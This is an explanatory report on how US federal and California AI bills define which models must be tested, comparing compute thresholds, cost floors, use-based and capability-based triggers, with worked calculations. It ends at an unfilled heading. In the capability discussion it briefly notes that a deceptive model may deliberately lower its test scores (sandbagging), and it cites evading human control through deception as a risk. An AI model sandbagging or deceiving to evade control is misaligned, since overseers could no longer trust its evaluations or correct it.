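# How federal bills decide which AI systems must be tested: compute, cost and capability definitions

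## What a coverage trigger is and how training compute is counted

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed bills that would require companies to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for serious dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. None of these bills is law. Each has a clause, called a coverage trigger, that defines which systems or companies it applies to. A common trigger covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), a figure that entered federal policy through a 2023 executive order.

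Without a trigger, a testing mandate would apply to every program that learns from data, including spam filters, or would leave officials to choose which systems it covers. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that officials already make such choices and that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". ARI wants legislation, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the claim is right, though, developers cannot know beforehand whether officials will hold up their next model. With a written trigger, they could at least determine whether the testing duty applies.

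Most of industry and government agree that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced systems, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They disagree about what to call it and which systems it should include. The 2023 executive order used "dual-use foundation models", the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and many researchers and some legislators prefer "frontier models". These terms overlap but are not synonyms, so each definition has to be read on its own.

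The proposals also differ in legal standing. A framework sets out what its sponsors want a law to contain. A discussion draft is bill text released for comment but not yet introduced in Congress. An introduced bill has a sponsor and a number and goes to a committee. Congress can pass a bill only after it has been introduced.

### Four things a trigger can measure

A trigger can be based on the model's training (its compute or cost), the developer's size, the system's use, or the model's capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compared eleven possible metrics on criteria including how early a regulator can learn the value and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies those two criteria to the four kinds of trigger.

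| What the trigger measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute or training cost | As an estimate before training, as a final figure afterwards | The developer, and in principle the company that rents out the chips |
| Developer's size | Before any particular training run, from the company's accounts | Auditors and financial regulators |
| Use of the system | Sometimes before release, often only after customers have put it to work | The business that runs the system and the agency that oversees its sector |
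| Capability of the model | After training, through tests | Anyone with access to the model and the skill to test it |

Some duties, such as guarding a model against theft during training, need a trigger that can be checked before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, says a company can estimate its training compute with high confidence between a few days and two weeks before the main training run, when it has committed its chips. Estimates made one to three months ahead are still substantially uncertain.

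A developer learns the cost of training at about the same time as the amount of computation, because it buys or rents that computation. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. They assumed an optimistic rental rate of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, and left out staff and experiments. As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less, so a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to a growing number of operations.

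Heim and Koessler argue that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's confirmation is also less reliable when the company belongs to the developer or works closely with it.

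Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid most of this by basing the trigger on the company. They suggest a measure such as total annual spending on AI research or on compute, which would still work if developers changed how they build models. It would cover the five to ten American firms that, by their count, produce frontier systems. But such a trigger is less precise, because it can cover a large company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones, and it misses a small company with a dangerous model.

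A use-based definition covers an AI system according to what it is used for. The same general-purpose model can draft letters or help run a water plant, and a use-based trigger applies only to the second use. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot list its uses in advance, and may never learn them once it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download.

Of the four, capability is the most closely tied to the danger and the hardest to establish. Tests can reveal a capability but can hardly rule one out. Heim and Koessler add that a developer may choose convenient tests, and that a company or a deceptive model may deliberately lower the scores, which researchers call sandbagging. Using capability to trigger a duty to test is also circular, because someone has to test the model first to find out whether the duty applies. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using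 compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which precautions a model needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that nobody has found a better technical proxy than compute, but conclude from its defects that the trigger should not be based on the model at all.

### Counting operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Computers do arithmetic on whole numbers (integer operations) and on numbers with a fractional part (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and the usual wording of the 10^26 threshold covers both. Training compute is the total number of operations used in all of training. People can easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

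The first way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the share of top speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At top speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26.

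Training never runs at the chips' top speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues report that it usually runs at 20 to 60 per cent of that speed. At 40 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, would cross the 10^26-operation threshold in roughly 29 days.

The second way starts from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first calculates the model's prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about four. The sum is six operations for every parameter and every token:

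**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training compute for a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens works out to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations. This rounds to 10^26 but is one per cent short of a trigger set at "greater than 10^26". Training on one trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the trigger.

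The estimate is not precise enough to support that distinction. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. Estimates based on hardware and estimates based on model design differ more, by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. Two honest calculations can therefore disagree about whether a model near the threshold is covered. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both the hardware and design figures and use their geometric mean. Heim and Koessler were less worried about the method because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a borderline case would not stay borderline for long.

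This form of the formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, count toward its compute. If the model in the example used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, training on the same 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the dense figure. A model's total parameter count is therefore not a reliable indicator of whether it crosses a compute threshold.

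### Which operations count

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, which teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. Inference means running a model to produce output, which in ordinary use leaves the parameters unchanged.

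Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1 per cent as much and recounting for every modified version would have burdened small developers. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent of the training budget, and they expected the share to rise. In a 2025 study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters.

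The wording of a definition can greatly change the compute count for reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to produce the attempts it learns from. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that it took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A definition that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the operations.

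Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would add only the compute used to produce those outputs to the smaller model's total. The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute that went into the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A small model distilled from one trained with more than 10^26 operations could therefore fall far below a 10^26 threshold under the first rule but above it under the second.

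Experts also disagree about whether to count failed work. Erben and colleagues leave out experimental branches that the developer discarded, because they see these as adding to general knowledge and not to the finished model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that this would let developers game the count by leaving out large parts of their work. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model keeps learning after release, since almost any use of it might then count as training.

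A drafter can also set separate compute thresholds for different stages of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists one proposal that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations in total and post-training above 10^23.

Compute counts have so far left out inference after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on it. The omission matters more now because models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, do better on many tasks when they use more computation to work through a question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes an admittedly imperfect measure that combines separately weighted logarithms of training and inference compute. This measure would also lose some of the early warning that makes training compute attractive, since customers can decide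 after release how much computation to use on a question.

### Catching too much and too little

A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers systems that do not pose the risk in question, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that do. Most triggers are both to some degree.

A compute threshold alone can cover too many models. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as one mark of a general-purpose model, but a model that can only forecast weather can exceed that figure. The guidelines therefore also require a model to be capable across a broad range of tasks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

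Ball and Ramakrishnan give o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, as an example of under-inclusion. It outperformed many frontier models of its day in mathematics and coding, and coding skill bears on the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it very unlikely that it reached 10^26 operations. They claim only that models of this type "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities", and readers who doubt that claim will not see a gap in coverage.

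Lowering a compute threshold misses fewer risky systems but covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. A threshold low enough to cover o1-mini would also cover many weaker models, and the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing as training methods become more efficient. Drafters can instead combine tests. Joining two tests with "and" covers fewer harmless systems but lets a developer escape coverage by avoiding either test. Joining them with "or" means a developer must avoid both, but it covers more harmless systems.

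## 2023: the origin of the 10^26 line and the first bills defined by use

The 10^26 line comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Two Senate proposals from the same autumn used other definitions. One, from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, described in words the models it would cover. The other, a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, listed uses.

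### Executive Order 14110

The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing certain AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, so Congress did not vote on these requirements.

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains both a verbal definition and a set of numbers. The definition is of a "dual-use foundation model", and a model has to meet all five of these conditions:

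- It learned from broad data.
- Its training "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word, without people labelling the data first.
- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters".
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

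The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

The last condition is a capability-based definition, and nobody can apply it with confidence before testing the model. The order dealt with this by attaching the reporting duty to "potential" dual-use foundation models and leaving Commerce to set the technical conditions that would identify them. Until Commerce did so, the duty applied to:

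- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, with more than 10^23 operations.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips, a training run would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

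The compute thresholds and the definition do not cover the same models. A language model with 30 billion parameters is large enough for the definition, and would meet the rest of it if it could help a novice make a weapon. But if it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a thirty-seventh of the 10^26 threshold. A biological model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold for biological models, although it has too few parameters for the definition and is probably too specialised. Its developer would still have had to report, because the plain wording of the interim rule covers "any model" above the thresholds.

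Commerce had the power to close such gaps by changing the compute threshold or replacing it with another technical test. The order directed it to define the conditions and then "update" them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

The order used 10^26 again in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The interim test there required both more than 10^26 operations and training on a cluster of the size described above, housed in a single data centre. A foreign customer who spread the same training across several smaller sites would have fallen outside the test.

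### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for either number. The best public account of the thinking is in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from 2024. People who had drafted such rules told the agency that the figure was an imperfect starting point. They wanted to separate the best models of the day from a more powerful next generation. (The report wrongly describes the threshold as operations per second.)

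Transformer's commentary *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* sets out the argument for a threshold above the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and below the compute expected for GPT-5. GPT-4 could not design biological weapons, but a successor might. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in models larger than any before. A threshold in that range would therefore identify the models worth testing. The argument supports this type of threshold but does not establish how the White House arrived at its figure.

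The models of the time fit this account. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months after the order, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, or 40 per cent of the threshold. The Associated Press found in 2024 that no publicly available model met a California bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million, though some companies had probably begun building one that would. But according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the training compute of notable models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, training compute would grow from the level of Llama 3.1 405B to 10^26 operations in about eight months.

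The documented reasons tie the line to existing models rather than to any measured danger, a point critics emphasized. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, thought the number was chosen in good faith but was already going out of date, because developers were getting more out of smaller models.

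Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, conceded that thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. He defended the operation count as "sort of the best thing we have", and thought some opponents were really trying to avoid regulation altogether. His defence depends on regulators being able to revise the number, which the order allowed. A bill that copied 10^26 without letting regulators update it would not meet that condition.

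President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal used the same number, 10^26 operations, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act later that year.

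### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework

Two years earlier the same senators had managed without a number. Their framework of September 2023, in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, would have required a licence from companies developing either of two kinds of model:

- "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)"
- "models used in high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)".

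To get a licence, a company would have needed, among other things, a programme of testing before release. The framework has no exemption for small companies. Because "or" joins the two categories, a powerful general model would have needed a licence whatever its use, and a weak model would have needed one if its use was risky enough.

The framework does not define "sophisticated", "general-purpose" or "high-risk", and gives only one example of each category. GPT-4, its example of a sophisticated model, could stand for any model that is as capable, in which case the category grows as cheaper models reach that level. It could also stand for the best models available, and GPT-4 itself would then eventually drop out. Companies could not have worked out from this text whether they needed a licence, though a framework can leave such questions to whoever drafts the bill.

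The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed the plan but argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that a bill must also include "specific criteria" for the systems that need a licence. It wanted an oversight body to adjust the thresholds as training methods became more efficient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise thought the government would have to define the key elements before it could license developers.

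### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) sorts AI systems by the decisions they make and has no compute threshold. Senators Thune, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 15 November 2023 with six other sponsors. "Critical-impact" systems would need a risk assessment and would have to meet federal testing standards, while "high-impact" systems would need a transparency report submitted to the Commerce Department.

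The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the whole text in December 2024, and the new version changed the definitions in ways that matter for coverage.

| Part of the definition | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Committee version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-impact uses | Collecting biometric data without consent; running critical or space-based infrastructure; criminal justice | Collecting or analysing biometric data without consent; running critical infrastructure in six listed sectors; criminal justice actions by governments and their contractors |
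| High-impact uses | Access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance | The same, plus government services |
| Link between a high-impact system and its use | "specifically developed with the intended purpose" of making such decisions | "specifically deployed" to make the decision or substantially replace human judgement |
| "Significant risk" | "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" risk of harm | Severe, high-intensity or long-duration harm, or a high probability of substantial harm |

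Both versions leave out systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency uses. The six infrastructure sectors in the later version are transport, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, and water and hazardous materials.

To be covered, a system must have a listed use and must also pose a significant risk to safety, or threaten constitutional rights, through the way it is used. Under the 2023 text, a risk must be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting, so a rare failure that blacked out a city for a day might not qualify. The 2024 text replaced the "and" in that list with "or", so severity alone could be enough.

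The change from "developed" to "deployed" also widened the bill. Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to reject job applicants. The 2023 definition arguably doesn't cover the chatbot, because nobody developed it specifically for hiring. The 2024 definition depends on what the employer deployed it to do. That definition still wouldn't cover software that ranks applicants for a manager who makes a real choice, because such software does not substantially replace the manager's judgement. For critical-impact systems, the committee did include tools that merely "facilitate" a human decision.

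Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that operates the system or offers it to others. The developer of the underlying model mainly has to give information to deployers it has agreed to serve. The executive order instead required the company training the model to report.

The bill's only size exclusion in 2023 applied to a separate duty, which required websites and apps that show AI-generated content to give their users a notice. A platform was exempt if its owner had no more than 500 employees, averaged under $50 million a year in gross receipts and handled the personal data of fewer than a million people. Platforms run solely for non-profit research were also exempt. Neither version of the bill had a size exclusion in its critical-impact or high-impact definitions, and the 2024 version dropped the size test from its definition of an online platform.

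### A chatbot and a grid controller

Two hypothetical systems show how much the approaches differ. The first is a general chatbot with a trillion parameters, all active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The company offers it for writing, coding and conversation, and nobody uses it for a decision on the bill's lists. The second is a model with 50 million parameters that a power company uses to switch parts of its grid on and off. By the same formula, training it on 10 billion data points would take roughly 3 × 10^18 operations.

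The executive order covers the chatbot because its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, so the developer has to report even if the model turns out to be harmless. The grid model's training compute is more than 30 million times below that threshold, so the order's model-reporting rule does not cover it, however much damage a fault could do.

S. 3312 reverses the result. The chatbot has no listed use, so it is neither critical-impact nor high-impact, even if it can explain how to culture a pathogen. Answering a user's question is not a decision about infrastructure, policing or access to credit. If a bank deploys the chatbot to decide on loans, the 2024 version of the bill could cover that system, and the bank would have the main duty.

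The grid model has a listed use, the direct management of critical infrastructure, so whether the bill covers it depends on the risk test, which is much easier to meet in the 2024 version. The 2023 version required the first risk assessment 30 days before a system was "made publicly available", which missed grid controls because a power company never releases them to the public. The committee fixed this by adding the word "deployed". In both versions, the duty applies only to non-government organisations, so a city-owned utility running the same model would not have to do an assessment.

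The Hawley-Blumenthal framework would probably cover both. The chatbot is the kind of general-purpose model its drafters had in mind. Switching a power network is plausibly a high-risk situation, although facial recognition is the only one the framework names.

### The case for and against coverage by use

A use-based definition applies to the organisation that knows most about the setting. The power company knows which circuits supply a hospital, and the developer of a general model usually does not. The definition also contains no number that becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that risk depends partly on where and how a model is deployed, which training compute does not measure. Cohere sells general-purpose models, so it has an interest in rules that place the burden on later users, but the grid example supports its point.

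Coverage by use can still include many organisations. In *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework*, the law firm DLA Piper calls the high-impact definition broad and expects the reports to require new testing and monitoring. With no size exclusion, a small landlord who lets software choose tenants could fall within the listed uses. The significant-risk test might exclude the landlord, but in practice the landlord would have to apply that test first.

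The larger objection concerns models that have no particular use. The Center for AI Policy points out that leading companies struggle to predict when new skills will emerge, so it would license advanced general-purpose models before anyone knows what customers will do with them. Because its proposal would also cover some harmless systems, it suggests a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as AI for autonomous transportation. S. 3312, by contrast, treats running transport infrastructure as a possible critical-impact use.

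The disagreement is partly about which harm the law should prevent. A faulty controller can cause an accident in one place, and a list of uses is a sensible way to find such controllers. A model can help a stranger build a weapon through an ordinary conversation, so no list of business uses would identify it in advance. Training compute may identify it, if dangerous ability does come with scale. The 2023 order's own definition was based on the ability itself. Executive Order 14409 returned to that approach in 2026 by calling for classified tests of models' cyber skills, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

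The Future of Life Institute proposed fixing S. 3312 by adding advanced general-purpose systems to the critical-impact definition. The bill would then have covered both the chatbot and the grid model, much as the Hawley-Blumenthal framework does. The committee did not include this change in its 2024 definition. If the senators had accepted it, they would have needed to define "advanced" by something other than a list of uses.

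## 2024: compute combined with purpose, and the training-cost floor

In 2024, four senators proposed to cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and was either general-purpose or meant for a sensitive field such as nuclear development. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The purpose and cost conditions each exclude some models that a compute threshold alone would cover, though not the same ones.

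### The Romney framework

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group on 16 April 2024. It would have required developers of frontier models to get a licence before release. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, sets two conditions for a frontier model:

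- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either "broadly-capable, general purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks", or intended for use in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The two conditions are joined by "and". The "or" applies only within the second, so a model built for bioengineering still has to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations.

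The senators took the number from Executive Order 14110. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed", which fits a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4. According to the framework, the number "would be reevaluated on a regular basis", but the senators did not say who would do this or whether they could change it without Congress. The senators had not chosen an oversight body either. Their four options were a committee of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

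### S. 5616

The four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024. They based it on the framework, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Developers would have to evaluate a covered model before deploying it, and Commerce could prohibit the deployment. The definition in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) keeps the framework's structure, with some changes.

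| Part of the definition | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| General-purpose models | Broadly capable and able to do a variety of tasks | The same |
| Specialised models | "intended to be used for" bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development | "designed to produce outputs relating to" biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities |
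| Location | No condition | Accessible to users in the United States |
| Revision | Regular re-evaluation, with nobody named to do it | Commerce recommends any changes to Congress at least every two years |

A model has to meet all three conditions on compute, purpose and location. Either general ability or a listed field satisfies the purpose condition.

The purpose condition excludes some models that a compute threshold alone would cover. A model that only forecasts weather would fall outside S. 5616 even if its training took 10^27 operations. A cancer-research model of that size, the case Ben Horowitz had raised, would still be covered because its outputs relate to biology. The change from "bioengineering" to "biology" also extends the bill to models that have little to do with weapons, such as one that predicts how animal populations move.

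S. 5616 does not cover dangerous models below its compute threshold. It has no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, so a biological model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which the order covered, falls short of the bill's threshold by a factor of more than 800. The sponsors could have covered such a model by joining compute and purpose with "or", but then the bill would also have covered every small chemistry program.

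On a literal reading, the location condition cancels the duty to evaluate a model before deployment, because a model that nobody outside the company can use yet is not "accessible to users in the United States". The bill does not define "users", so employees who try out the model might count. A court would probably avoid a reading that defeats the bill's main duty, but adding "or intended to be accessible" would settle the question.

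Only Congress could change the 10^26 threshold, whereas under the executive order Commerce could update the threshold itself. Subparagraph (B) of the definition, headed "Alternate definition", only requires Commerce to send Congress recommendations, "if any". Commerce would have to base these on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so it could recommend a capability-based definition. Even then, 10^26 would apply until Congress passed another law. In the two years between recommendations, training compute would grow sixteenfold if it kept doubling every six months, the rate researchers had measured for notable models.

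The sponsors wrote that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", yet the definition has no cost or size test. The bill also counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer, with no minimum. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a covered model would arguably have the same duties as the company that built it.

### The Center for AI Policy's tiers

A week before the Romney framework, the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. This was model legislation, a text that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will adopt it. The blogger Zvi (2024), in *RTFB*, quotes its definitions, which sort systems into tiers:

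- **Low concern:** systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks. At first, this meant any system with less than 10^24 operations in its final training run.
- **Medium concern:** systems with a small chance of acquiring such a capability. At first, this meant 10^24 operations or more, unless the system belonged in a higher tier.
- **High concern:** systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities "at or very near the frontier".
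- **Extremely high concern:** a category that a new federal agency would define within 12 months.

The developer of a medium-concern system would have to test it every month during training. If the system scored 80 per cent on any of the listed benchmarks, it would become high-concern and need a permit, and the developer would have to report the result and stop training. The proposal uses compute to decide who must test and test results to decide who needs a permit. This avoids the circularity of basing the duty to test on capability, which has to be measured by testing.

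The compute threshold is one-hundredth of the one in S. 5616, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 times that much compute. Zvi thinks the threshold should have been higher. He also objects that the proposal doesn't provisionally define the top tier, because the agency could later set it much too high or too low. The agency would review the high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate. Zvi says it should also remove any that are no longer needed.

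The proposal has a short application form for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting. Zvi would base this exemption on a system's underlying capabilities, because a developer's description of its purpose may be wrong. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, warns that a powerful model trained for a narrow task may acquire broad abilities in the process. To predict supply and demand well, for example, a model might have to learn a lot about how the world works.

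S. 5616 partly avoids this problem because its general-purpose condition depends on what a model can do. The bill could cover a forecasting model with broad capabilities, but someone would first have to discover them.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents a later version, with permits based on independent private audits.

### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in August 2024. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan that included testing. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives two ways for a model to be covered before 2027:

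- The developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million.
- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and that computing power cost more than $10 million.

Each route requires meeting both the compute threshold and the cost threshold. The second route applies to a company that retrains someone else's covered model so heavily that the result is practically a new one. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 10^25 operations would not have become its developer, even if it spent $14 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning compute would have had no duties under the bill.

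The definition is unclear about whether a company must count training that another company did. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 3 × 10^25. The fine-tuning route does not apply, because the original was not a covered model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would pass the compute threshold of the first route, but only if the original training counts.

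An earlier version of SB 1047 covered models that met either of two tests. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the first was training with more than 10^26 operations, and the second was based on what the model could reasonably be expected to do. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the second test covered models expected to match the performance that more than 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. As algorithms became more efficient, this test would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The version that passed dropped it and had the cost floor, which has the opposite effect because a model needs more compute to reach the floor as computation gets cheaper.

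Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he raised concerns about which models it covered.

### From operations to dollars

The cost of the computation depends on how fast each chip works and what an hour on it costs:

**cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × hourly price**

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40 per cent of its top speed, and rents for $2 an hour. The calculation for 10^26 operations is then:

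- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 = about $139 million.

Heim and Koessler's estimate for 2024 was half that, $70 million. Their lower rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour explains little of the difference. At that price, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to perform about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is 70 per cent of the top speed used here and above the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent, though an H100 can run faster with less precise numbers. SB 1047's floor lies between the two estimates, so the bill would cover a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations under the higher estimate, but only one trained with more than 1.4 × 10^26 under the lower.

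Newer chips lower the cost. Nvidia's B200, which succeeded the H100, has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same number format. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours, which cost less than $100 million if the chip rents for less than about $3.24 an hour. Rental prices vary with demand and contract length, so the table uses two assumed prices for the B200, followed by two hypothetical cost reductions.

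| Chip and price | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | SB 1047 covers training runs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 an hour | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| B200 at $4 an hour | $123 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| B200 at $3 an hour | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Half the cost of the row above | $46 million | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| One tenth of the H100 cost | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^26 |

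In the first two rows, whether the bill covers a model depends on the compute threshold. In the other rows, it depends on the cost floor, so each fall in price lets a developer do more training without being covered. In the last row, a developer could use seven times the compute threshold and still not be covered.

The fine-tuning rule would take longer to change in this way. At the H100 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the $10 million floor would affect which models the rule covers only after costs had fallen by more than three quarters.

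California's Government Operations Agency could not have corrected this. From 2027 it would have updated the two compute thresholds every year, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says it could not change the dollar amounts. Lowering a compute threshold has no effect when a training run needs more compute than that to reach the cost floor. In the last row of the table, even if the agency had set the threshold at 10^25 operations, the bill would still have covered only training runs above 7.2 × 10^26.

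The dollar amounts would have risen with consumer prices from 2026. At 3 per cent inflation, $100 million becomes $116 million after five years. Adjusting for inflation makes sense for things that get more expensive, such as rent or wages, but the price of computation has been falling.

### Whose price, and the price of what

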